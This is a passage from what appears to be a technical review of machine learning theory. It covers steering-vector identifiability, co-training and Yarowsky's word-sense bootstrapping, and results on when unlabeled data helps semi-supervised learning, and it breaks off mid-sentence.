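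Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that this conclusion doesn't follow. For small changes, the effect of a steering vector v is approximately:

o ≈ o₀ + αJv

Here o is the model's scores for each possible next word, o₀ is those scores without steering, α is the steering strength, and J is the matrix of rates at which the scores change with the activations. If Jv₀ = 0 for some vector v₀, then adding v + v₀ to the activations has the same effect as adding v. For example, if the scores depend only on the sum of two activations, then adding (1, 0), (0, 1) or (3, −2) gives the same result. We can't tell from behavior alone which of these is the "formality" direction, and the same would apply to a direction for truth.

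The argument requires the linear approximation to hold and some directions to have no effect. The second condition may not hold, because a model has many more possible next words than activations in a layer, so every direction could have some effect. The proof also treats the same directions as ineffective for every prompt, even though the matrix J changes from prompt to prompt.

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on five traits: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. They added random vectors at right angles to each steering vector and used automatic classifiers to rate the resulting text. The ratings differed by an average of only 0.12 standard deviations for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen. In a separate test across different kinds of prompts, however, the difference reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness on the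 prompts most like those used to build the vector. They attribute this to noisy classifiers.

The next-word scores are a more direct test, and they give weaker support. Steering Qwen towards truthfulness moved its scores by a distance of 113, and adding the perpendicular vector moved them by a further 118. The added vector therefore had a large effect, even if the classifiers didn't detect it. Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasize that it moved the scores less than replacing the steering vector with a random one of the same length, by a ratio of 0.67 to 0.73 for Qwen, but geometry alone predicts about that ratio. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random vectors of equal length are almost perpendicular, so replacing one with the other is a change about √2 times as large as adding one, and 1/√2 is 0.71. Llama's ratios, from 0.47 to 0.68, are lower than geometry alone would predict. The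 mathematical point holds wherever ineffective directions exist, but these experiments don't show that random perpendicular directions are ineffective.

In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether interpretability methods recover concepts that the researchers had put into the text. They generated 382,459 sentences, each labeled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and ran them through two small language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. They then compared probes trained on the labels with sparse autoencoders, which learn without labels to represent activations as a long list of features, with only a few active at a time.

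The probes matched the concepts much better, except when two concepts were almost perfectly correlated in the training data. Most autoencoder features responded to a single concept, but each concept was spread over many features, and a probe generally needed about ten of them to reach its full accuracy. One type of autoencoder learned from the differences between paired sentences, much as Locatello and colleagues' models had learned from paired images. It identified the concepts equally well however strongly they were correlated, as its theory predicts.

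Mueller and colleagues then changed the strongest feature for one concept and measured the effect on the model's output. This often altered several other concepts too, even though the features had looked cleanly separated in tests of what each one responded to.

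## Two views of the same example: co-training, 1995 to 2017

The models in the previous section used pairs of related images or sentences to find hidden factors that single examples left undetermined. One example can also supply a pair if it has two descriptions, each enough to label it. Researchers first used this to distinguish the meanings of ambiguous words such as "plant", which can mean a living thing or a factory.

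### Seed words

*Unsupervised Word Sense Disambiguation Rivaling Supervised Methods* (Yarowsky, 1995) describes a program for picking the right sense of each occurrence of an ambiguous word without anyone first labeling thousands of sentences. The program relies on two regularities, that nearby words are strong clues to a word's sense and that a word rarely changes sense within one document. Yarowsky checked the second on 37,232 hand-labeled occurrences of ambiguous words. When a word occurred more than once in a document, 99.8% of its occurrences had the document's majority sense. But about half of all occurrences were of words that appeared only once in their document, so the second regularity didn't help with them.

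For the 7,538 occurrences of "plant" in his collection, the method worked as follows:

1. Choose a seed word for each sense, "life" for living things and "manufacturing" for factories, and label the occurrences that have a seed word nearby. This gave 82 living plants and 106 factories and left 98% of the occurrences unlabeled.
2. Train a classifier on the labeled occurrences. It ranks nearby words by how strongly they favor one sense ("animal" for living things, "equipment" for factories) and judges each occurrence by the strongest clue present.
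3. Apply the classifier to every occurrence and keep the labels whose probability exceeds a threshold.
4. Optionally, if one sense dominates a document, extend it to the document's other occurrences.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the labels stop changing.

Step 4 can help the program find clues that never appear near the seeds. If a document has "plant life" in one sentence and "plant cells" in another, the program can learn that "cell" indicates a living plant.

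This is self-training, except that the program withdraws a label if new examples weaken the evidence for it, and may later assign the other one. Yarowsky reported that this corrected most early mistakes, although a strong misleading clue could become entrenched. To dislodge such clues, he widened the window of nearby words after the labels had settled and randomly varied the threshold.

Yarowsky tested his method on twelve words in a collection of 460 million words. Always choosing the more common sense was right 63.9% of the time on average, and a classifier trained on hand-labeled examples was right 96.1% of the time. With only two seed words, Yarowsky's method reached 90.6%. With seeds from dictionary definitions it reached 94.8%, and applying the document regularity in every round raised this to 96.5%. This last comparison slightly favors his method, because the hand-trained classifier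 didn't use the document regularity. Without the regularity, the best version of his method scored 95.5%.

The choice of seeds mattered a lot for some words. For "sake", which can mean a benefit or a drink, two seed words gave 59.6% accuracy, worse than the 82.8% from always choosing the more common sense. Seeds taken from a dictionary gave 95.8%.

The seeds break the symmetry in this method by tying each group of occurrences to a sense. Yarowsky contrasted this with an earlier method by Schütze, which grouped the occurrences of a word without any seeds. The groups did not necessarily match the dictionary senses, so Schütze made up to ten groups for each word and read 10 to 20 sentences from each to decide which sense it represented.

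### Compatible labelings

Blum and Mitchell saw Yarowsky's method as a case of something more general. Each occurrence of "plant" has two views, the document it appears in and the words around it, and either should be enough to determine its sense. They called a pair of classifiers, f₁ for the first view and f₂ for the second, compatible with the data if f₁(x₁) = f₂(x₂) for every example (x₁, x₂) that can occur. Unlabeled data can rule out incompatible pairs, as it did with the six web pages. Later theorists extended compatibility to constraints other than agreement between views.

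They pictured the web pages as a graph. Each distinct page text is a point on the left, each distinct set of link words is a point on the right, and each page is a line joining its text to its link words. The lines form connected components, which are the groups of pages that must share a label, as in the six-page example. The number of labels a program needs therefore depends on the number of components. If component j contains a share Pⱼ of the pages, and somebody labels m random pages, the chance that the next page falls in a component without a label is:

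Σⱼ Pⱼ(1 − Pⱼ)ᵐ

Five labels reduce this chance to 1 in 32 if there are two components of equal size, but only to 95% if there are 100.

An unlabeled page joins two components when its text belongs to one and its link words belong to the other. Suppose there are N texts and N sets of link words, half of each belonging to course pages, and any text can occur with any set of link words from the same class. There are then N²/2 possible pages, but Blum and Mitchell calculated that on the order of N log N unlabeled pages are enough to join each class into one component.

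Conditional independence has the same effect on the graph, because every course text can then occur with every kind of course link. Each class forms a single component, so only the intended labeling, its negation and the two constant labelings remain compatible.

At the opposite extreme, the two views are identical. If the links to every page repeated its text, each distinct text would connect only to its own copy and form a separate component. Any classifier agrees with itself, so every labeling would be compatible and unlabeled pages would teach the program nothing. For example, suppose we know that every course page contains the word "course", and we find a page without it. If the views are independent given the label, the links to this page help train the link classifier because they are a random sample of links to non-course pages. If the links copy the text, we learn only that links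 without "course" point to non-course pages, which we already knew.

### A weak rule as a noisy label

Blum and Mitchell's theorem shows that, under conditional independence, a weak hint such as the word "handouts" is enough to pick out the intended labeling from the four compatible ones. The hint is a rule h that uses only the text, and the proof treats its predictions as noisy labels for the links.

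Let p be the share of pages that are course pages, c the share to which h applies, and q the share of those that are course pages. Suppose h applies to pages containing "handouts", with p = 0.22, c = 0.10 and q = 0.60. Among 1,000 pages, the numbers are:

| | "Handouts" | No "handouts" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course pages | 60 | 160 | 220 |
| Other pages | 40 | 740 | 780 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

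If the program labels the 100 handouts pages "course" and the rest "other", it mislabels 160 of the 220 course pages (72.7%) and 40 of the 780 other pages (5.1%). In general, the two noise rates are:

α = 1 − qc/p for course pages

β = (1 − q)c/(1 − p) for other pages

Adding them gives:

α + β = 1 − c × [q(1 − p) − (1 − q)p] / (p(1 − p)) = 1 − c(q − p)/(p(1 − p))

For these numbers, the sum is 1 − 0.038/0.1716, or about 0.78. It is below 1 whenever q is greater than p, that is, whenever course pages are more common among the pages h selects than among pages in general.

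Any sum below 1 is enough. In the example, the program can change about 40% of the "other" labels to "course" at random. This lowers the noise rate on course pages from 72.7% to 43.4% and raises the rate on other pages from 5.1% to 43.4%. Both classes now have the same noise rate, and it is below 50%, so learning methods that tolerate this kind of noise need only more examples. The true rates are unknown, so the program tries every possible amount of relabeling and compares the resulting classifiers on separate data.

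Independence ensures that the noise is unrelated to the links. Whatever their links are like, 27% of course pages and 5% of non-course pages contain "handouts". With enough pages, a program can therefore classify link words by how often "handouts" appears on the pages they point to. The Spanish pages from the first example break independence because Spanish course pages never contain "handouts". The rate for their links would be 0%, so the program would class them with links to non-course pages.

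If q equals p, the noise rates add up to 1 and the labels carry no information. If q is less than p, the program learns the negation. Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues (2016), in *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise*, explain that some condition like this is unavoidable because, without a limit on the total noise, the noisy labels have a mirror solution, as Hui and Walter's tuberculosis tests did. Blanchard and colleagues measure noise as the share of wrong labels within each labeled group, which is 40% and 18% in the example, but requiring these two rates to add up to less than 1 is equivalent. Hui and Walter used the same inequality to choose between their two solutions.

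Blum and Mitchell's proof assumes that each view determines the label with certainty. Blanchard and colleagues allowed the classes to overlap, but instead required that neither class's distribution be a mixture of the other's and some third distribution. They used their results to extend the co-training theorem.

### Twelve labeled web pages

The algorithm that Blum and Mitchell tested is more gradual than the one in the proof. Their data were 1,051 pages from the computer science departments of four universities, of which 22% were course home pages. In each of five trials they set aside 263 random pages for testing and gave the program the labels of three course pages and nine others. The program then followed these steps:

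1. Draw a pool of 75 unlabeled pages.
2. Train one classifier on the text of the labeled pages and another on the words in links to them. Both used naive Bayes, a simple method that combines the evidence from each word as if words were independent given the label.
3. Have each classifier label the one page in the pool that it rates most likely to be a course page and the three that it rates most likely to be something else.
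4. Add these pages, with their new labels, to the labeled set and refill the pool.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until 30 rounds are complete.

The combined classifier in the table multiplies the probabilities from the other two. The figures are average error rates on the test pages.

| Training | Text classifier | Link classifier | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 labeled pages only | 12.9% | 12.4% | 11.1% |
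| Co-training | 6.2% | 11.6% | 5.0% |

The combined classifier's error rate fell from about 11% (29 of 263 pages) to about 5% (13 pages). Always answering "other" would have given an error rate of 22%. The link classifier improved little, perhaps because links contain few words.

The experiment covered one data set and one category, and Blum and Mitchell said that further experiments would be needed to establish how the algorithm behaves in general and what caused the improvement. The experiment also used outside information beyond the twelve labels. They added one course page for every three other pages because this roughly matched the true proportions, which kept the classifiers from drifting to a constant answer.

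### Replacing independence with weaker conditions

Blum and Mitchell's theorem gives no way to calculate a classifier's error from things one can measure. In 2001, Dasgupta, Littman and McAllester, in *PAC Generalization Bounds for Co-training*, supplied one, while keeping the independence assumption. Consider the pages that the link classifier labels "course". Let d be the share of these that the text classifier labels differently, counting only pages on which it gives an answer. The text classifier's error rate on true course pages is then, with high probability, at most:

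(d + e) / (1 − 2d − 2e)

Here e is an allowance for sampling error that shrinks as the number of unlabeled pages grows. If e is negligible, 5% disagreement means at most 5.6% error, and 20% disagreement means at most 33%. This is because, under independence, the text gives information about the links only through the label, so two classifiers that often agree must both be tracking the label.

The denominator has to be positive for every label, which excludes constant classifiers. If no page receives the label "other", the disagreement for that label can't be estimated. But the bound holds only up to a renaming of the labels, and Dasgupta and colleagues relied on a small labeled sample to choose the names.

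They acknowledged that independence is at best approximately true in practice. When it fails, the bound can be badly wrong, as the six pages in two languages show. The two language classifiers never disagree, so a large collection of such pages would give a bound close to zero, yet the classifiers mislabel half the pages whichever language gets which label.

*Bootstrapping* (Abney, 2002) refined the analysis of co-training and gave a theoretical justification for Yarowsky's algorithm. It showed that the two methods rest on different independence assumptions, although they had looked like versions of one idea. It also relaxed the requirement for co-training to a condition Abney called weak dependence. Within a class, for any set of texts S₁ and any set of links S₂, P(S₂ | S₁) must be at least some fixed fraction of P(S₂). Texts and links may therefore be correlated, as long as no combination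 of them is impossible.

In 2004, Balcan, Blum and Yang, in *Co-Training and Expansion*, showed that even this is more than co-training needs. Let S₁ be the texts that the text classifier confidently labels "course", and S₂ the links that the link classifier confidently labels "course". The course pages are ε-expanding if, for every such pair of sets:

P(exactly one classifier is confident) ≥ ε × min[P(both are confident), P(neither is confident)]

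All the probabilities are over course pages only. When one classifier is confident about a page and the other isn't, the second can learn from that page, so the condition guarantees that such pages exist until nearly all the course pages are labeled.

The three course pages from the first example don't meet this condition. If the classifiers are confident about English texts and English links, both are confident about pages 1 and 2, and neither is confident about page 3, which is in Spanish. The label "course" cannot spread to page 3 because there is no page on which only one classifier is confident. If we add a course page with Spanish text and English links, the link classifier labels it, and the text classifier learns from it that Spanish homework pages are course pages. Page 3 then gets its label in the next round. The new page also rules out the language reading, because its text and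 links are in different languages.

Expansion is much weaker than independence. In one case, each view of a positive example is a point with d coordinates, and the second view copies the first except for one coordinate, which is redrawn at random. Two regions that differ in every coordinate never occur together, so weak dependence fails. The views still expand, with ε on the order of 1/d. Redrawing one coordinate is therefore enough to avoid the problem of identical views, though labels spread slowly when d is large. The two halves of the contrast pairs used to probe language models are also nearly identical, and a later section considers whether conditions like expansion hold for them.

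Their other example shows why co-training needs many rounds. Suppose the texts fall into many clusters and the links do too, and each cluster occurs with only three clusters in the other view. A label on one text cluster reaches three link clusters, then up to six more text clusters, then up to twelve more link clusters. Under independence or weak dependence, the label would reach nearly the whole class in a single round, so the earlier theorems gave no reason to repeat the procedure. The number of rounds that Balcan and colleagues derived is on the order of:

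(1/ε) × log(1/final error) + 1/(ε × initial coverage)

The initial coverage is the share of course pages about which at least one classifier is confident at the start.

The theorem also has a demanding condition, that the classifiers must never be "confident but wrong". Some simple learners meet it. For example, if the positive examples fill a rectangle, a program can output the smallest rectangle that contains the ones it has seen, which will never include a negative example. Naive Bayes doesn't guarantee this. Expansion is also a property of the course pages, so a program with only unlabeled data can measure how the pages in its graph are connected but can't confirm that connected pages are of the same kind.

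### Why more rounds can make things worse

Balcan and colleagues simulated co-training with classifiers that are sometimes wrong. They gave each of the two views 5,000 positive and 5,000 negative clusters, and linked every cluster in one view to three in the other. Each link went to the wrong class with probability 10%, 1% or 0.1%. The simulation started from a few correct positive labels, and accuracy rose and then fell at all three noise rates.

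Their approximate model of the process explains the pattern. If a share x of a class has the label "positive", each round adds roughly εx(1 − x) to that share, an amount that is largest when x is one half and small near 0 and 1. At first the label covers many true positives and few negatives, so it spreads faster among the positives. When it covers 90% of the positives and 10% of the negatives, both shares grow by the same amount, and with classes of equal size accuracy peaks at 90%. After that, few positives are left to label, so the label spreads faster among the negatives. If nobody stops the process, every example ends up labeled positive and accuracy falls to 50%.

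So a program that keeps enforcing agreement on noisy data can end up at one of the constant labelings. In this model the peak comes when half of the examples have been labeled positive, which is also the true proportion of positives. Someone who knew that proportion would know when to stop, but they couldn't work it out from the agreement between the views.

Researchers also saw this outside simulations. Pierce and Cardie (2001) examined the limitations of co-training on large language data sets. Wang and Zhou (2017), in *Theoretical Foundation of Co-Training and Disagreement-Based Algorithms*, cite work in natural language processing in which the classifiers stopped improving after a number of rounds and got worse if training continued. Their general explanation is that the classifiers become more alike as they label more examples for each other, until they almost never disagree. Co-training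 has then become self-training, and any errors the classifiers share go uncorrected.

Their guarantee of improvement therefore requires the two initial classifiers to disagree by more than both ε₁ + ε₂/2 and ε₂ + ε₁/2, where ε₁ and ε₂ are their error rates. If both are wrong on 10% of examples, they must disagree on more than 15%. Independent errors would produce 18% disagreement, and the maximum is 20%, when the classifiers are never wrong on the same example. This is consistent with the earlier result that low disagreement implies low error, because that result concerns classifiers with independent views after training, while the disagreement here is what the classifiers can still learn from each other before training.

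The source of the disagreement doesn't matter in this analysis, so two different learning algorithms can replace the two views. Wang and Zhou tested this on the text of Blum and Mitchell's web pages by pairing one algorithm with each of two others. The algorithm improved more with the partner it disagreed with more. In their other experiments, error and disagreement mostly leveled off together. They also questioned the usual practice of adding the most confidently labeled examples to the training set, since confidence may be unreliable, and proved their bounds for examples chosen at random.

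Wang and Zhou were also the first, as far as they knew, to give a necessary and sufficient condition for co-training to succeed. For each view, they draw a graph that links two examples if the classifier would infer the label of one from the other. When neither graph links examples of different classes, co-training labels every example correctly if and only if each unlabeled example has a path to a labeled one. The path can combine links from both graphs. One can check this condition before training.

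Real graphs contain wrong links, so a second condition is needed. In every newly reached group, correctly labeled examples must influence each unlabeled example more than wrongly labeled ones do. The two conditions together are still necessary and sufficient, but checking the second requires the correct labels, which co-training is supposed to find.

Most data also come without two natural views. Wang and Zhou report that Nigam and Ghani got co-training to work by splitting one set of features in two, provided that many of the features were redundant. With enough redundant words, each half of a page's vocabulary can be sufficient to classify it. But an artificial split does not separate the intended label from other properties of the whole text. Both halves of an English page are in English, so classifiers that sorted pages by language would still agree.

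## When unlabeled data cannot help, 2000 to 2019

Co-training can make classifiers worse because each one trains on the other's mistakes. Unlabeled data can also do harm when a program never uses its own guesses as labels. Cozman et al. (2003), in *Semi-Supervised Learning of Mixture Models*, showed that it can raise a classifier's error rate in situations where more labeled data would lower it. This was surprising because in Castelli and Cover's setting unlabeled data supplies everything except the names of the classes. Cozman et al. traced the harm to bias, the error that remains with any amount of data because the program's model of the data is wrong.

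### How unlabeled data can raise the error rate

A program that fits a latent class model to labeled and unlabeled examples together chooses the parameters that make both as probable as possible. If λ is the share of examples with labels, it maximizes:

λ × average of log p(x, y) + (1 − λ) × average of log p(x)

Here x is an example's inputs and y is its label. The left-hand term measures how well the model describes inputs together with their labels, and the right-hand term measures how well it describes inputs alone. If the model is correct, the true parameters maximize both terms. If it is wrong, the parameters that maximize one term may not maximize the other, and adding unlabeled examples moves the fit towards the parameters that best describe the inputs alone.

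Suppose a program uses naive Bayes to separate course pages from other web pages by three properties: whether the text mentions homework, whether the text is in English, and whether the links are in English. Half the pages are course pages and half are in English, and language is unrelated to the label. The homework property matches the label on 90% of pages. The independence assumption of naive Bayes fails here because the text and the links are always in the same language.

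With many labeled pages and no unlabeled ones, the program learns that homework is a good clue and that language is useless. It misclassifies 10% of pages, the lowest possible rate here. But these parameters give each of the eight combinations of the three properties a probability of 1/8, although the four with text in one language and links in the other never occur. The remaining four each occur on a quarter of the pages. If the model's two classes stand for English and Spanish instead, it gives each of these four its true probability of 1/4, which makes every unlabeled page twice as probable.

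The twelve labeled pages include some course pages in Spanish, which is evidence against dividing the classes by language. But the model can treat those pages as rare exceptions, and a thousand unlabeled pages easily outweigh them. The program therefore sorts pages by language and is wrong on half of them, even though the model describes the inputs much better with the unlabeled pages than without them.

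### One set of inputs, many labelings

Even a perfect description of the inputs may not determine the labels. Suppose the examples are points on a line, half between 0 and 1 and half between 9 and 10. The left clump could be "yes" and the right "no", or the reverse, or the boundary could run through the middle of a clump. All these cases produce the same unlabeled data. The probability of an example and its label is P(x) × P(y | x), and unlabeled data gives information only about P(x). To learn about P(y | x) from unlabeled data, a program needs an assumption that connects it to P(x) or limits the possible labelings.

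In *Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help?* (2008), Ben-David, Lu and Pál asked how many labels unlabeled data can save without an assumption connecting the distribution of the inputs to their labels. They compared a supervised program, which has only labeled examples, with a semi-supervised program, which learns from labeled and unlabeled data and was allowed to know the exact distribution of the inputs. Both had to reach an error of at most ε, with a probability of failure of at most δ, for the hardest labeling in a given class of rules. Ben-David and colleagues conjectured that for each class there is a constant c such that some supervised program never needs more than c times as many labels as the semi-supervised one, whatever the distribution.

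They proved versions of this for rules on a line when the distribution is smooth. The simplest such rules are thresholds, which label everything to the left of some point "yes" and everything else "no". A program that knows the distribution can replace each point by its percentile, which spreads the points evenly between 0 and 100. In the two-clump example, the gap from 1 to 9 shrinks to the single value 50. Unless we assume that boundaries tend to fall in gaps, a boundary at 50 is no more plausible than one at 37. All smooth distributions are therefore equally hard for a program that knows them.

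Knowing the distribution still saves some labels. A simple supervised program can put the boundary at the rightmost "yes" it has seen, and it needs at most this many labels:

ln(1/δ) / ε

A program that knows the distribution can put the boundary halfway between the rightmost "yes" and the leftmost "no", with half of the intervening probability on each side. It needs at most:

ln(1/δ) / (2ε) + ln 2 / (2ε)

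For ε = 1% and δ = 5%, these formulas give 300 and 185 labels. Ben-David and colleagues also proved that, for small ε, no semi-supervised program can do much better than the second formula, so unlabeled data reduces the number of labels needed for thresholds by at most about a factor of two. For noisy labels and rules made of up to d intervals, supervised and semi-supervised programs both need on the order of (2d + ln(1/δ)) / ε² labels.

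### The fate of the conjecture

Darnstädt, Simon and Szörényi (2013), in *Unlabeled Data Does Provably Help*, confirmed part of the conjecture and refuted the rest. They considered noise-free labels and let the supervised program make twice as many errors as the semi-supervised program, because without this allowance such results fail even for simple classes. If the class contains a finite number of rules, including "always yes" and "always no", the supervised program needs at most on the order of ln(number of rules) times as many labels. For an infinite class with a finite VC dimension (the largest number of examples that the rules can label in every possible way), this factor is at most on the order of the VC dimension times log(1/ε).

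But Darnstädt and colleagues also showed that no single constant works for all classes, and that for some classes with infinite VC dimension no factor is large enough. *The information-theoretic value of unlabeled data in semi-supervised learning* (Golovnev, Pál and Szörényi, 2019) gives a simpler variant of their example. Suppose the label of a page is "yes" exactly when the page contains one particular word from a list of n words, and nobody knows which. One of these words appears on half of all pages, and each of the others on 1% of them.

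Unlabeled pages show which word is the common one. If the label follows that word, a few labeled pages will confirm it. If the label follows a rare word, "always no" is right on 99% of pages, so the program doesn't need to find out which rare word it is. It therefore has only two rules to compare, "follow the common word" and "always no", however long the list of words.

A program without unlabeled pages has to find the right word by comparing the labels with the list. Suppose the label follows the common word and the program has four labeled pages, two of each kind. A given rare word matches all four labels by chance with probability 0.01² × 0.99², or about 1 in 10,000. With a million rare words, about 98 will match, and the program can't distinguish them from the common word. More labels would rule out these coincidences, but the number needed grows with log n, where n is the number of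 words on the list. Golovnev and colleagues proved that the gap between the number of labels needed with and without unlabeled pages is as large as the VC dimension allows, up to a constant, since the VC dimension of this class is log₂ n rounded down.

They also proved that for the class of all possible labelings, unlabeled data saves at most a constant factor in error and failure probability, so it is essentially useless. The VC dimension of that class can be enormous, so a large VC dimension doesn't guarantee that unlabeled data will help much. In the word example, unlabeled data helps even without the assumption that labels follow common words, because it shows that nearly all the rules are almost the same.

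In the infinite version, Darnstädt and colleagues' program can learn with a fixed number of labels, but the number of unlabeled examples it needs grows with the length of the list, which has no limit. In *When can unlabeled data improve the learning rate?* (2019), Göpfert, Ben-David and colleagues argued that a fair comparison should set the amount of unlabeled data in advance as a function of the amount of labeled data, and use the same set of tasks throughout. They proved that under these rules, finite unlabeled data can't make an unlearnable problem learnable.

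Unlabeled data can still make learning faster. Göpfert and colleagues constructed problems in which the excess error (the error above the best achievable) falls in proportion to 1/√ℓ for supervised programs, where ℓ is the number of labels, but 1/ℓ for semi-supervised ones. Halving the excess error then takes twice as many labels instead of four times as many. In another of their problems, the semi-supervised excess error falls exponentially with ℓ. Because they designed these problems, the results show that such gains are possible but not how common they are.

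### Assuming that clusters share a label

Most practical methods assume that the distribution of inputs is related to their labels. The cluster assumption is that two examples probably have the same label if a path through densely populated regions joins them, so class boundaries run through regions with little data. Entropy minimization, a later method that trains networks to give confident answers on unlabeled data, relies on the same idea.

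In 2007, Rigollet, in *Generalization error bounds in semi-supervised classification under the cluster assumption*, made this precise. Choose a density λ and keep only the regions where the density of the inputs is at least λ. The assumption is that the best label is constant within each connected region. A program can then estimate the regions from unlabeled data and let the labeled examples in each region vote. If it knows the regions exactly and has n labeled examples, its excess error within them is at most:

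2 × Σⱼ δⱼ × exp(−nδⱼ² / 2)

δⱼ is the share of all examples in region j, multiplied by how one-sided its labels are on average (0 for an even split, 1 for unanimous labels). Suppose two regions each contain half the examples, and 90% of the labels in each are the same. Then δⱼ = 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.4 for both. The bound is 2.9 percentage points with 50 labels and 0.05 percentage points with 100.

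This rapid improvement applies only inside the dense regions. Outside them, the assumption gives no information, so the program learns from labels alone, at the usual slower rate. If any fixed share of the examples lies there, the overall rate doesn't improve. The user can lower λ to include more examples, but this makes the assumption stronger, because regions that were separate may merge. The bound also weakens for regions with a small δⱼ, and *Improvability Through Semi-Supervised Learning* notes that the analysis therefore doesn't hold uniformly over all distributions.

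Ben-David and colleagues showed that a vaguer version of the assumption, that the best boundary lies where data are sparse, can mislead even when each class forms a single clump. Suppose the "no" examples follow a bell curve centered at 0 and the "yes" examples an equal curve centered at 2, both with standard deviation 1. The best boundary is at 1, but the combined data are densest there, so a program that looks for a sparse region will put the boundary elsewhere. If one curve is wider than the other, there may be a sparse region between them, but not at the best boundary. Cutting at the sparsest point raises the error by about a quarter in one such example, and doubles it in an extreme example with two triangular distributions.

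Lafferty and Wasserman's 2007 paper *Statistical Analysis of Semi-Supervised Regression* examined similar assumptions for predicting a number instead of a class. One common justification for using unlabeled data is the manifold assumption, that inputs with many measurements lie on a surface with few dimensions. Lafferty and Wasserman proved that ordinary supervised methods adapt to such a surface without unlabeled data, and learn as fast as if the inputs had only those few dimensions. They also showed that popular methods that penalize different predictions for nearby examples, labeled or not, converge at the same rate as ordinary ones.

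Lafferty and Wasserman did find faster methods, but only by assuming a specific connection between the inputs and the answers. For example, if the curvature of the function to be learned equals the curvature of the density of the inputs, the squared error for inputs with D measurements falls as n^(−8/(8+D)) instead of n^(−4/(4+D)). With four measurements, this is n^(−2/3) instead of n^(−1/2). It is hard to see why real data should satisfy that equation, so they suggested more flexible versions of it. Because semi-supervised methods often worked in practice, Lafferty and Wasserman concluded that the standard explanations for their success were wrong.

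Niyogi (2013) replied that knowing the surface does help for some classes of problems. The argument assumes a program that is given the exact surface or learns it from unlimited unlabeled data, and Göpfert and colleagues later criticized this kind of comparison.

### How far apart the clusters must be

Singh, Nowak and Zhu (2008), in *Unlabeled data*, explained part of the disagreement by the gap between clusters. For any fixed gap, enough labeled examples make unlabeled ones unnecessary, because the labeled examples alone show where the clusters are. But for a given number of labels, some problems have gaps so narrow that supervised learning fails, even though a program that knew the clusters would make few errors. Theorists who hold the gap fixed and let the number of labels grow without limit will therefore miss the benefit of unlabeled data.

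The range of gap widths for which unlabeled data helps depends on the number of examples. If m points lie at random in a d-dimensional cube of side 1, each has about 1/m of the volume to itself, so neighbors are about m^(−1/d) apart. A program can't detect a gap much narrower than that. In Göpfert and colleagues' summary, unlabeled data helps when the gap is wider than roughly u^(−1/d) but narrower than ℓ^(−1/d), where u is the number of unlabeled examples and ℓ the number of labeled ones.

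| Measurements per example (d) | Narrowest gap visible with 10,000 unlabeled examples | Narrowest gap visible with 100 labeled examples |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.63 |

These figures leave out constants, but they show how the range narrows as measurements are added. The widest useful gap is ten times the narrowest with two measurements, but only 1.6 times with ten. *Generalization Bounds For Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Learning With Autoencoders* (2019) restates the theorem behind the lower limit, under which a semi-supervised program can match one that knows the clusters once the gap exceeds a constant times ((log u)² / u)^(1/d).

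Göpfert and colleagues object that the range moves as the numbers of examples grow, so the comparison always uses problems that the semi-supervised program can solve and the supervised one can't. The range is still informative for somebody with 100 labels and one problem.

*Can semi-supervised learning use all the data effectively?* (2023) later compared semi-supervised learning with two simpler strategies. One ignores the unlabeled data, and the other learns the groups from unlabeled data and uses labels only to name them. In the setting the paper analyzes, no semi-supervised program improves on the error rates of both strategies at once, whatever the amounts of labeled and unlabeled data. A semi-supervised program could still reduce error by a constant factor, because the result only limits how fast error falls as data grows.

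### Balcan and Blum's compatibility framework

Balcan and Blum, whose full account appeared in 2010, put the different assumptions into one framework. The user chooses a function that scores, from 0 to 1, how compatible a classifier is with an unlabeled example. For co-training, the score is 1 if the classifiers for the two views agree and 0 if they don't. For the cluster assumption, it can be 0 if the class boundary passes close to the example and 1 otherwise. A classifier's unlabeled error is 1 minus its average score, and estimating it requires no labels.

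In the simplest case, the class C contains a finite number of classifiers, and one of them is always correct and fully compatible. The program discards every classifier that conflicts with an unlabeled example, then picks any remaining one that fits the labels. To reach an error of at most ε with a failure probability of at most δ, it is enough to have:

unlabeled examples: (1/ε) × [ln|C| + ln(2/δ)]

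labeled examples: (1/ε) × [ln|C(ε)| + ln(2/δ)]

The factor 1/ε appears because a classifier that is wrong on a share ε of the examples passes m checks with probability at most e^(−εm). The term ln|C| reflects the number of classifiers that must be checked against the unlabeled data, since each is another chance for a bad one to pass by luck. C(ε) is the set of classifiers whose unlabeled error is at most ε, so ln|C(ε)| reflects how many classifiers the labels must still choose among. The 2 in ln(2/δ) comes from splitting the permitted failure probability δ equally between the two steps.

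For example, suppose C contains a million classifiers, of which 20 are nearly compatible, and ε and δ are both 5%. The program needs 351 unlabeled and 134 labeled examples. By the same reasoning, it would need 337 labeled examples without unlabeled data. The saving in labels depends entirely on how few classifiers are compatible. If every classifier is compatible, as when the two views in co-training are identical, C(ε) equals C and there is no saving. C(ε) also includes any classifiers symmetric to the correct one, such as its negation, and only labels can rule these out.

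Darnstädt and colleagues restate a version for infinite classes in which every classifier counts as compatible. The number of unlabeled examples it requires is on the order of:

[VC dimension × log(1/ε) + log(1/δ)] / ε²

The number of labels is on the order of log(N/δ) / ε, where N is the smallest number of classifiers such that every classifier in the class gives nearly the same answers as one of them. The learner uses the unlabeled data only to measure how much classifiers differ. In the word example, N is 2 at a suitable precision, which is why so few labels are enough.

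Ben-David and colleagues objected mainly that the framework offers no way to check the compatibility assumption. If the correct classifier has a low compatibility score, the program discards it, and more labels can't bring it back. They proved that unless every classifier in the class is close to a compatible one, for some labeling the error stays above a fixed level however many labels the program receives. A supervised program that ignored compatibility would eventually learn that labeling.

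### Whether the label causes the inputs

In *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (2012), Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues proposed a way to predict which problems have a connection between P(x) and P(y | x). They assumed that the process that generates a cause is separate from the process that turns it into an effect, so the distribution of the cause contains no information about how it produces the effect.

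Suppose the inputs cause the label, as when a program predicts a protein from the genetic message that cells use to build it. Then P(x) describes the cause and P(y | x) the mechanism, so more unlabeled messages reveal nothing about the mechanism. Now suppose the label causes the inputs, as with handwritten digits, where the writer first decides on a digit and then draws it. The distribution of the inputs is then:

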